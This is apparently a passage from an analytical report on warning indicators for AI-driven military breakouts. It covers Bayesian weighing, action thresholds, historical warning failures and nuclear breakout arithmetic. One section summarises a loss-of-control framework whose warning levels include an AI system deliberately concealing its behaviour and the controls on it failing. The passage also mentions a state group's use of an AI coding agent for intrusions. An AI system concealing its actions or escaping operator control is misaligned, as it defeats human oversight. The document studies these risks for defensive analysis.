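The results were modest. The contractor recorded 113 attacks between July and September 2017. Adding up the monthly figures, the system issued 174 warnings, of which 41 matched an attack of the right type on the right day. It missed the other 72 attacks, and about three in four of its warnings were wrong. For comparison, the developers generated random warnings at the rate of past attacks, and about 21 of those roughly 73 warnings were right. The system therefore caught about twice as many attacks as random warnings did, but a slightly larger share of its warnings were false.

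The developers reported this as a 45% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision *P* (the share of warnings that are right) with recall *R* (the share of attacks that get a warning) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A single score does not show the extra false alarms. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves, without the human analyst who would normally screen the warnings first. The warnings came an average of three days before the attacks.

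Goyal and colleagues, who worked in the same programme, also had data from two organisations. Security blogs best tracked the attacks on one, and hacker forums best tracked those on the other. An indicator that works for one target may be much weaker for another, even when the attacks are of the same type.

These systems had hundreds of recorded attacks to learn from. No AI-driven breakout has been recorded, so analysts have to reason out their indicators instead of deriving them from data. In *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023), the non-profit research company MITRE recommends developing indicators of the attacker's intent, because a terrorist's cyber attack may be tactically identical to anyone else's. A military AI programme can be just as hard to tell from a commercial one, so the indicators that separate them will mostly concern who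 is using the model and for what.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Nobody has seen a full case of either an AI-driven military breakout or a loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. The report, which the Institute for Security and Technology published in February, distinguishes indicators ("What should we watch for?") from indications ("What are we seeing happen?").

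This separation is worth copying because a detailed list of things a rival might do can start to feel like evidence that the rival is doing them, especially to someone who has read it several times. Keeping observed cases in a separate record, which may be nearly empty, guards against that.

The framework also has six warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 can mean isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 can mean several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment by the system, or measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures do not work.

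The level rises mainly as the evidence moves from the laboratory into ordinary use. A breakout list can do the same, because a model's test score is weaker evidence of military power than a unit's performance. But the level-4 rule about three indicators encourages analysts to count indicators, which Grabo warned against. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also take no position on the current level, so readers cannot see how they would apply the scale in practice. And they concede that systems may already be in use at scale by level 4. A breakout scale would also warn too late if its upper levels depended on seeing the finished force.

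### The list

The table below is illustrative and untested. An asterisk marks a step that has a precedent, though none of the precedents comes from an AI-driven breakout. The other steps are conjecture, as are all the ratings and most of the lead times.

A "low" diagnostic value means the observation is less than twice as likely with a breakout under way as without one. "Medium" means two to five times as likely, and "high" means more than five times. Lead time runs from when outsiders could notice the step to when the rival could use the capability.

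| Stage | Indicator | Likely source | Innocent explanation | Diagnostic value | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research advance | A university group working on AI for undersea sensing stops publishing* | Journals, conference programmes | Lost funding, a commercial contract | Medium | Years |
| | A developer's models improve much faster than its compute grows* | Company reports, outside tests | Better methods, copying from a stronger model | Low | Months to years |
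| 2. Concentration of resources | Institutes tied to the armed forces buy restricted AI chips* | Procurement records, court cases | Ordinary defence research | Low | 1–3 years |
| | A large data centre goes up with no identifiable customer | Satellite images, permits, power data | A secretive commercial tenant | Low | 1–4 years |
| | Specialists in sonar, submarine tracking and machine learning join the same unnamed institute | Staff lists, human sources | Civilian ocean research | Medium | Years |
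| 3. Trained model | Independent testers find a jump in hacking skill* | Government test centres | A better commercial coding model | Low | Weeks to months |
| | A developer finishes a powerful model but does not release it* | Leaks, employees, early customers | A safety review, a planned launch | Low | Weeks to months |
| 4. Military adaptation | A combat command orders a frontier model for its closed network | Procurement notices, contractors | Translation, paperwork | Medium | 6 months to 2 years |
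| | New data links connect sensors, headquarters and launchers* | Intercepted signals, budgets, military journals | Routine modernisation | Medium | 1–3 years |
| 5. Testing and training | Troops practise using the new system and defending against it* | Exercises, military journals | Precaution against a rival's AI | Medium | 6 months to 2 years |
| | A much smaller staff assigns targets faster in several unscripted exercises | Observers, intercepted orders | A well-rehearsed staff, older automation | High | Months |
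| | A cyber unit rehearses on a copy of a particular foreign military network | Human sources, access to the unit's computers | Contingency planning | Medium | Days to weeks |
| 6. Fielding at scale | Factories build drones or sensors far faster than peacetime use requires | Satellite images, suppliers' records | Exports, restocking | Medium | 6 months to 2 years |
| | Most units of one type receive the system with spare parts and trained operators | Satellite images, human sources | Ordinary replacement | High | Weeks to months |
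| | Intruders enter many unrelated networks through unknown flaws | Victims' security teams | Exploits bought or stockpiled over years | Medium | None to weeks |

The precedents come from very different sources. Flyorov noticed the missing fission papers, and C4ADS found the chip purchases. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have measured jumps in hacking skill. Claude Mythos Preview is an example of both a withheld model and a gain that compute alone probably does not explain. Soviet analysts followed the American effort to link sensors with missiles, and Soviet troops rehearsed both sides of a contest involving such systems in the 1983 Zapad exercise.

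Only the lead time for data centres is based on measurements, which come from Epoch AI's construction dates and end when electricity arrives. The cyber entries are the least certain. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, call the precise capabilities and timeline of AI-enabled cyber operations unknown. Riedel and Runge (2025) found in exploratory work that cyber attacks on states cluster in time and correlate with physical conflict, so a wave of intrusions rates as weaker evidence of a new capability during a border crisis than in a quiet month.

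Both high ratings fall in the last two stages because the technology is dual-use. In the early stages, a commercial programme does most of the same things as a military one, and by the time a unit does something no company would do, little lead time is left. The two medium-rated entries in the first two stages are therefore worth more effort than their ratings suggest. Both concern undersea sensing, a field in which a large group of specialists has few commercial reasons to disappear from view.

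The stages could mislead people, as the time stages in early Cold War lists did. They are meant to show what a rival still has to do, not when it will do it, and a rival can work on several stages at once.

### Reading a mixed pattern

Suppose a rival has doubled its spending on AI data centres in two years and its armed forces have signed thirty contracts with AI developers, but analysts have seen no unit train with the new systems. A government would learn little from an analyst who counted the indicators ticked off and reported that the rival had reached stage four of six, or from one who considered only fielded capability and reported nothing.

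A better analyst would first ask who looked for the training, and where. Perhaps satellites regularly cover the rocket force's ranges and foreign attachés attend some of its exercises, but nobody can see inside the cyber command's buildings. Seeing no training is then a true negative, in Grabo's sense, for the rocket force, but only a lack of information for the cyber command.

The analyst can then list the competing explanations and what else she would expect to see if each were true. If the build-up is mainly commercial, the data centres should have paying customers, and most of the contracts should cover things like translation and maintenance schedules. If a serious military programme is at an early stage, operator courses and new posts in combat units should follow within a year or two.

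The armed forces might also have bought something they cannot use. Officers would then complain in military journals, and contracts would lapse without being replaced. Assault Breaker roughly fits this pattern. It had money, contracts and live tests, but no service was willing to adopt the whole system.

The rival could also train in secret, but that should leave gaps elsewhere, such as a brigade that misses its usual exercises or a range that closes without explanation. A few dozen specialists could train for cyber operations indoors, however, and an outsider might notice nothing.

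Where coverage is good, the lack of training makes a large advantage in drones or targeting unlikely in the next few months, because troops need practice before they can rely on a new system in combat. It is much weaker evidence about an advantage two years from now, and it should hardly change the estimate for cyber operations.

Her report could state that the rival is investing seriously, that the rocket units under observation show no ability to use AI on a large scale, and that she cannot judge the cyber command. It should also name the next thing to look for, in this case operator courses at the rocket force's schools. She should read the contracts more closely, since one that names a command and its radar data is more useful evidence than twenty for office software.

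Suppose that two of those schools open operator courses six months later, and that a headquarters with half its former staff assigns targets twice as fast in an unscripted exercise. The table requires several such exercises for a high rating. But these two observations should still raise her concern more than another doubling of data-centre spending would, because a commercial boom would explain the spending but not the courses.

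### Stages that a rival could skip

A rival can skip any step that someone else has already taken. In cyber operations, it could skip most of the list. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code did not have to make a research advance, build a data centre or train a model.

Such a group would still have to study its targets and get into their networks. Defenders can look for this on systems they control rather than in a foreign country, so the early phases in IARPA's description, such as reconnaissance, probably give better warning on this route than anything in the first three stages of the table. But a skilled intruder might leave very few traces, and a defender who found some would not know whether AI was involved.

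For **faster command and targeting**, a rival could again start from somebody else's model. It would still need connections to sensors and launchers, but it may have built those years ago for other reasons. The stages can also occur out of order. An army might spend five years practising with a model too mediocre to cause concern, then load a much better one overnight, with as little outward sign as the Patriot update at Dhahran. Adaptation and training would then come before the trained model, and the remaining lead time would be days rather than the months given in the table for stage three.

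Analysts can prepare for this by recording which foreign units already depend on AI software that their engineers could replace. These units deserve attention even if their current models are poor, because if commercial models suddenly improved, the units could adopt them with little further preparation.

**Autonomous forces in large numbers**, stage six, are the part of the list that a state can least avoid. It could put small, cheap models in its drones and so avoid both the research advance and the giant data centre. It might test the drones in an ally's war instead of on its own ranges. But it would still need factories, stocks of parts, and people to launch and repair thousands of machines. An analyst could therefore reasonably start at stage six and work backwards.

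In **AI-accelerated weapons research**, combat units may never use the model itself. Scientists might use it to design a better sonar, which engineers would then have to build and test at sea. Analysts would see nothing at stages four and five for years, and might wrongly conclude that the project had failed. The most important indicators here are the table's entries on specialists and missing papers, along with prototype trials, though the trials would look like any other naval research until someone learned how well the prototype worked.

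### Evidence that should lower concern

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote an American military definition of an indicator as information about whether an adversary will "adopt or reject a course of action". A list that covers only signs of adoption can only raise the estimated likelihood of a breakout. For each feared step, the list therefore also needs a sign that analysts would expect to see if the rival were not taking it.

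The German lecture lists that Peierls checked are an example of an indicator that counts against a breakout. A modern equivalent would be sonar and machine-learning specialists who keep publishing, keep their students and attend the same conferences. For data centres, it would be proof that outside customers are using most of the chips. For targeting, it would be a series of exercises in which headquarters stay as large and as slow as before, particularly if officers had a strong incentive to make them smaller and faster.

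Rejection by the intended users is also strong evidence. If an army cancels its AI contracts and moves the money and engineers to other work, a breakout by that army in the next year or two becomes much less likely. Announcing the cancellation would be weak evidence on its own because a rival could easily fake it, but moving the people and money is harder to fake, at least for long.

Some developments should lower concern even if the rival's programme is doing well. A defender that has patched the relevant flaws, dispersed its launchers or fielded the same AI has less to fear from an unchanged rival. An analyst who watches only the foreign side will miss these changes. If a developer in the rival country publishes the weights of what appears to be its best model, the rival has given up some of its lead, although the developer may have kept a stronger version.

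Reassuring evidence about one route should not make analysts less concerned about the others. For example, slow exercises in the rocket force are good evidence about targeting but almost no evidence about hacking. The absence of a reported step is also weaker evidence if no one was in a position to see it.

Analysts should attach a date to each expectation before they start looking. If they think operator courses would follow a serious contract within 18 months, and they can observe the schools, 18 months without a course should lower their estimate. Without a date, they can always say the courses are still to come.

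### Does a public list help the rival?

A rival could use a published list to decide what to hide. It could ask its universities to keep publishing a few harmless papers, strip the names of military commands from procurement notices, and stop its developers from reporting hacking scores. All of this would take little effort. The hackers DARKMENTION tracked could similarly have moved their conversations to another forum, and Goyal and colleagues note that malicious actors already disguise their activity. A rival that wanted to frighten its neighbours could also use the list to choose which steps to fake.

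The usual reply is that some preparations are hard to hide or avoid. Computers give off heat even if their owner knows that analysts look for it. A rival that trains its troops only indoors and in small groups will have fewer troops who can use the system, so secrecy reduces the advantage the system gives it. Factories that build drones by the hundred thousand need suppliers, power and transport, and a state that spreads the work over many small workshops will usually pay more for each drone.

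This reply works well for drone fleets and for targeting systems that troops have not used before. It is much weaker for cyber operations, where the rival has few large preparations to hide. It also fails where a civilian industry provides cover at no extra cost, as vaccine production did for Soviet biological weapons. A commercial data centre, which its owner would have built anyway, gives a military AI user the same cover.

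Concealment can create new evidence, but only if analysts know the state's normal behavior. A state that read this list and suddenly removed a whole subject from its journals would repeat the mistake that alerted Flyorov. If it had always kept the subject secret, analysts would see no change.

A government can reduce the harm by publishing general indicators and keeping the details secret. Most entries in the table would be obvious to a competent foreign security service, but the names of the brigades, chip dealers and institutes under observation would not be, nor would the speed at which an exercise starts to look suspicious. Patton's colleagues planned a similar division. Publication also makes people outside government more likely to report evidence. Much of it would first reach them, for example through an AI company's security staff or a chip dealer's bank, and they are unlikely to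 report a step unless they have been told that it matters.

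## Weighing the evidence and setting the warning threshold

An analyst who has seen several of the steps on the list still has to say how likely a breakout is. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is an observation's diagnostic value written as a number. If several observations are independent, the analyst multiplies their ratios.

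In an invented case, an analyst begins with a 2% probability that a rival navy is heading for a breakout in undersea warfare. She learns that sonar and machine-learning specialists have joined the same unnamed institute (likelihood ratio 5), that the submarine command has ordered a frontier model for its closed network (likelihood ratio 3), and that crews are practising with a new search system (likelihood ratio 4). Her starting odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying them by 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 gives odds of 60 to 49, or a probability of about 55%.

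That figure assumes none of the three observations makes the others more likely, whether or not a breakout is under way. The assumption may well be false, because a bigger budget for the submarine fleet could pay for the institute, the model and the exercises without any breakout. Suppose the first observation still multiplies the odds by 5, but the other two together multiply them by only 1.6. The combined ratio is then 8, the odds are 8 to 49, and the probability is about 14%. The same problem arises if all three reports come from one source.

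Steps that have not happened are also evidence. The staged list has 15 entries, and an analyst who multiplies the likelihood ratios of only the three that were observed is selecting the alarming ones. If collectors looked properly for the other 12 and found nothing, and each absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, the 55% falls to about 26%, even if all the entries are independent.

The starting probability matters just as much, and nobody has a good way to choose it, because no breakout has been recorded. With a likelihood ratio of 60, an analyst who starts at 0.5% ends at about 23%, and one who starts at 5% ends at about 76%. I don't have much faith in either result.

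 The arithmetic is still useful, because it lets two analysts find out whether they disagree about the reports or about what they believed beforehand.

### An early experiment in scoring indicators

*A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Ramsey and Boerner, describes an attempt to quantify indicators in the early 1960s. They used the National Indications Center's list, which by then had 123 entries, and asked whether different kinds of hostile action would produce different patterns. If so, analysts could compare incoming reports with a written standard instead of a mental one.

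They set out seven hypotheses: premeditated surprise attack, pre-emptive attack, escalation from limited to general war, limited war, guerrilla warfare, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and the suppression of an internal conflict. Five people experienced in warning scored 28 of the indicators against each hypothesis, from +2 (strong evidence for it) to −2 (strong evidence against it). The judges agreed closely on many indicators and hardly at all on some. Their written reasons showed that some had understood the hypotheses differently, and clearer definitions removed much of the disagreement.

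For the statistical analysis, Ramsey and Boerner kept only eight indicators, averaged the judges' scores, and used an IBM 709 computer to combine them into new scales. Two of the new scales held 76% of the information. On a graph of these two scales, limited war, guerrilla warfare and internal suppression formed a cluster, and the diplomatic crisis was nearby. The three hypotheses about general war were far from the cluster and from each other.

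Some scores reflected what an attacker would want to hide. Recalling scientists from abroad counted towards escalation rather than pre-emption, apparently because foreigners would notice the recall, so a state planning to strike first would avoid it. A sudden softening of propaganda counted towards a surprise attack, since it might be meant to lull the victim.

The result showed that experienced analysts shared a fairly consistent picture of how wars begin. Ramsey and Boerner did not compare the scores with real crises, so they did not establish whether that picture was accurate. They also admitted that the judges had scored each indicator alone, though some belong together, and that the scores ignored how likely each step was to occur or to be noticed by an outsider. The scores cannot be converted into probabilities either, because adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios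 only if a point always stands for the same factor, and the judges had no such rule.

### How sure leaders need to be before they act

The probability at which a government should act depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *B* the net loss that it avoids by acting on a true one. If the probability of a real threat is *p*, the expected gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, is

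*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *B*), which is the warning threshold for that action.

Suppose that buying decoys and varying submarine patrol routes would waste 1 unit of money and effort if the alarm were false, and save 19 if it were true. The threshold for taking these steps is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Bombing the rival's naval laboratories could start a needless war if the alarm were false, for a loss of, say, 400 units. If the alarm were true, the bombing might fail or still start a war, so the net loss avoided might be only 100. The threshold for bombing is then 400/(400 + 100), or 80%.

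The analyst in the invented case got 55% or 14%, depending on how far she assumed her three indications shared a cause. Both figures are above the threshold for the decoys and below the threshold for the bombing, so leaders considering only those two actions don't need to settle how independent the indications are. They would need to settle it for an action whose threshold falls between the two figures, such as an expensive emergency shipbuilding programme with a threshold of 30%.

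The formula compares each action with doing nothing. Once the decoys are in place, a breakout would do less damage, so bombing would prevent less. If *B* for the bombing fell from 100 to 50, its threshold would rise to about 89%. Taking a small precaution early can therefore make a drastic act harder to justify later, which is a good reason to take the precaution.

Officials may also apply the formula to their own interests instead of the country's. A minister whose career would suffer from an expensive false alarm, but who expects to leave office before any breakout, has a much higher threshold than the country's interests justify. Analysts can't fix this, but they can report a probability instead of deciding on the minister's behalf that it is too low to mention. Telling a leader about a 10% risk does little harm, whatever the leader decides.

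### How false alarms accumulate

A warning system that seems reliable over three months can look very unreliable over ten years. If it has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each quarter, and the quarters are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average there would be two. A service that watched four rivals separately, with the same false-alarm rate for each, would almost certainly raise at least one.

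Real breakouts would presumably be much rarer than false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one in the decade and the system would catch it 80% of the time. The expected number of true alarms over the decade is then 0.08, compared with two false ones, or about 25 false alarms for every true one. Leaders who ignored every alarm would usually be right, but they would also ignore the warning of a real breakout.

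Requiring stronger evidence for every alarm would reduce false alarms but also delay or suppress some true ones. A second check is often better. If it removed 90% of false alarms, their quarterly rate would fall to 0.5%, and the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would fall to about 18%. The check has to use different evidence, since a second reader of the same misleading report may well make the same mistake. The American network that detected the first Soviet atomic test used laboratory work and further flights as its second check.

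### Israel's alerts in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received warnings that Egypt would attack in May. One source was Ashraf Marwan, a Mossad informant and son-in-law of the late President Nasser. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the warnings more seriously and put the army through months of costly preparations, known as Blue-White. Egypt did not attack in May, and Zeira's reputation rose.

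Egypt and Syria massed their forces again that autumn. Zeira's staff interpreted the Egyptian movements as an exercise, and on 5 October he still considered war improbable. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert, but the government did not call up the reserves, on which Israel's defence depended. Marwan's final warning reached Israel's leaders early on 6 October. They began a large mobilisation that morning and expected the attack at about sunset, but it came at about two in the afternoon.

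The earlier alert made another one harder to propose, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the surprise. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields. Anyone who firmly believed this would naturally explain almost any troop movement as an exercise. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph adds that secret listening devices in Egypt, which commanders thought were operating, had not been activated when they were needed. The lack of warnings from the devices seemed reassuring but was not evidence that Egypt had no plans to attack.

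Israel's leaders drew too strong a lesson from May 1973, because anyone who always predicts peace will usually be right. Some historians think Egypt planned an attack that month and postponed it, so the warning may have been right.

"Low probability" also didn't settle whether the government should mobilize. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Calling up some of the reserves a day or two earlier would have been expensive, but a far smaller loss, so the probability of war needed to justify it was probably low as well. The government could therefore have been wrong to wait even if Zeira was right that war was unlikely.

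### Operation RYaN

The Soviet Union had the opposite problem in the early 1980s, when its warning system added to its leaders' fears. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, announced RYaN, a joint effort with military intelligence to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The name is an acronym of the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, and the historian Christopher Andrew later published some of Moscow's orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). The London office had to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars, and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

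Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated the details as grounds for concern and asked for more. Because the officers would have sent such reports as readily in peacetime as before a war, the reports had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind, however many arrived.

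The KGB also had a computer model of the balance of power. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret report written in 1990 by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model used about 40,000 weighted items and set American power at 100. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, but by 1984 the model put it at 45. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike if its lead grew large enough, so a drop in the Soviet score looked to them like a greater risk of attack.

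But the number measured relative strength, so a weak Soviet economy could lower it even if the United States had made no preparations for war. An index of AI chips or test scores would have the same defect if leaders used it to judge a rival's intentions. It would be more reasonable evidence of capability, provided someone had checked its weights.

Historians disagree about how close this fear came to causing a war. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. American intelligence concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. The 1990 report criticised that conclusion and judged that the fear had probably been real. Nate Jones reached a similar view in *Able Archer 83* (2016). Simon Miles, in *The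 War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used Warsaw Pact archives to argue that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Pact's observers had watched the exercise calmly.

The aircraft alert doesn't show that the Soviet government was frightened, because a merely careful one might also have ordered it. There is good evidence that RYaN encouraged bad reporting, and much weaker evidence that it nearly caused a nuclear war.

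### What analysts' judgement adds, and where it goes wrong

Someone has to estimate the probabilities that go into Bayes's rule, and much of the skill is noticing what a formula would miss. An experienced analyst may know that two reports came from the same informant, or that a navy holds the same exercise every autumn. She can also recognise an important step that is missing from the indicator list.

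People are worse at combining the evidence. In a well-known experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards, people had to judge which of two bags some poker chips came from. One bag was 70% red and 30% blue, and the other was the reverse. When 12 draws, with each chip put back before the next, produced eight red chips and four blue ones, people typically said there was a 70% to 80% chance that the bag was the mostly red one. The correct answer is 97%.

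They make the opposite error when a single vivid report conflicts with the background rate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a city in which 85% of the taxis were green and 15% blue. A witness who could tell the colours apart 80% of the time said that a taxi in an accident was blue. Many people put the chance that it was blue at 80%, but the correct figure is 41%, because green taxis were so much more common. Intelligence analysts have far messier evidence than either problem provides, but they can easily make both mistakes.

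*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) adds that analysts work under time pressure with limited data, become attached to their existing picture of the world, and sometimes don't know that a relevant source exists. But their reasoning is easy to explain, and it is clear who is responsible for it.

AI tools can read much more material, but Balakrishnan and colleagues found no system in April 2025 that could reliably predict geopolitical crises. Such crises are rare, so there is little data to train on, and many depend on the impulses of one leader. Both problems would apply to a breakout, and newer models don't remove the shortage of past cases. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommended treating a model's output as one data point for an analyst to compare with others, rather than as finished intelligence.

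### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a chatbot's answer apparently became finished intelligence. A report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

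According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, which military decision-makers are used to trusting.

Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, after they looked at the report more closely and found the error. One source said the report "almost started a war".

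The account rests on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Retellings differ on whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the classified intercepts with public information. This difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a person who chose the sources would have had a better chance of noticing that they didn't support the answer.

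The background rate should have made everyone cautious. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries such parts, and that a chatbot flags one in every 1,000 harmless manifests. About 10 of every 11 flagged ships would then be harmless. The analyst may have had other reasons to suspect this ship, which would make the flag more likely to be correct. But boarding a Chinese vessel during a war is close to the drastic end of the scale and needed much stronger evidence than one unchecked identification.

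The second use of AI did a different kind of damage by removing the signs that the evidence was thin, without adding any new evidence. If another analyst had cited the report, and a third had cited them both, a commander might have counted three independent sources when all three relied on the same mistake. With a label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo, readers would have known what to check.

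One of CNN's sources said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Some officials also said the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general to investigate the ship report, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

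## What nuclear breakout time can and cannot teach

Nobody can give a well-founded probability for an AI-driven breakout. Analysts of nuclear programmes avoid part of this difficulty by estimating how quickly a state could act, which doesn't require predicting whether it will. *Nuclear breakout time* is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It is narrower than a military breakout because it doesn't include the time needed to build a weapon or a stronger armed force.

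*Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (Bernard, 2023) reported an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank. Despite the headline, the 12 days covered only the nuclear material, a limit people often miss. Iran's engineers would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, machine it, and surround it with explosives that squeeze it evenly from all sides. American estimates usually stop at a device fit for a test explosion, and fitting a warhead to a missile would take longer.

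In an open breakout, a state uses plants that inspectors already know about and tries to finish before anyone can stop it. In a secret breakout, it enriches uranium at a hidden plant, or diverts material from a known one and conceals the loss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, lists several ways to conceal such a loss in its safeguards glossary, including falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection.

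Published breakout times normally assume that a country would use its known nuclear plants. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that the American government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official defended breakout time as a useful way to structure negotiations, which is a more modest purpose than predicting what Iran would do.

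### The arithmetic of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant takes in a mass *F* of uranium and turns out a mass *P* of product and *W* of waste, and *x* is the share of U-235 in each, then

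*F* = *P*(*x*ₚ − *x*ᵥᵥ)/(*x*_F − *x*ᵥᵥ), where ᵥᵥ marks the waste, and *W* = *F* − *P*

SWU = *P*·*V*(*x*ₚ) + *W*·*V*(*x*ᵥᵥ) − *F*·*V*(*x*_F), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*))

The function *V* is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction.

Suppose a state wants 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 25 kg of U-235. If it starts with uranium enriched to 60% and leaves waste at 20%, it must feed in 48.6 kg, of which 20.8 kg becomes waste. The enrichment takes 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081, or about 62 separative work units (SWU). A plant doing 5,000 SWU a year would finish in four and a half days.

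The table repeats the calculation for other starting materials, with waste at 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 20% respectively.

| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work needed | Time at 5,000 SWU a year | Time at 20,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.71%) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 391 days | 98 days |
| 5% | 618 kg | 1,070 SWU | 78 days | 20 days |
| 20% | 157 kg | 261 SWU | 19 days | 5 days |
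| 60% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days | 1.1 days |

Quadrupling enrichment capacity cuts breakout time by 75%, but starting with 60% enriched uranium instead of natural uranium cuts it by almost 99%. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of U-235, uranium enriched to 5% for reactor fuel has 19, and 60% enriched uranium has fewer than one. A state that has made reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. These figures assume ideal conditions, and real operators would need extra time to connect the centrifuges and fill them with gas.

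### Significant quantities and detection goals

The 25 kg in the example is the IAEA's *significant quantity* for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% U-235). The figure for plutonium is 8 kg. A significant quantity is roughly how much material someone would need before the agency could no longer rule out a bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that skilled designers need much less and that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth. Despite this disagreement, inspectors everywhere count in the same units.

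The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. It allows 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for its pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20%. These figures are cautious because the agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else in the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center explains that inspectors should detect a diversion in roughly the time the conversion would take. The agency's traditional detection goals are one month for unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

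A one-month goal is too slow if the state can enrich the material in a week, because the state could start the day after inspectors left and finish about three weeks before they returned. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Those frequent inspections gave governments a much better chance of seeing an open breakout in time.

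### Iran's breakout time before and after the 2015 agreement

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could run 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, with a capacity of at most about 5,000 SWU a year. It could keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which holds about 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. To make a bomb, it would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, so the top row of the table roughly matches the official breakout time of at least a year.

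The United States left the agreement in 2018. From 2019, Iran exceeded the agreement's limits on its uranium stockpile, enrichment level and number of centrifuges. In the American estimates below, the first breakout time comes from the Obama administration, and the last two bomb times come from Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The other American estimates come from the Congressional Research Service.

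| Period | Time to produce the material | Time to build a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the agreement | 2–3 months | About a year |
| Under the agreement | At least a year | About a year |
| Spring 2022 | As little as a week | About a year |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than a week | 3–6 months |
| After the strikes | n/a | 9–12 months |

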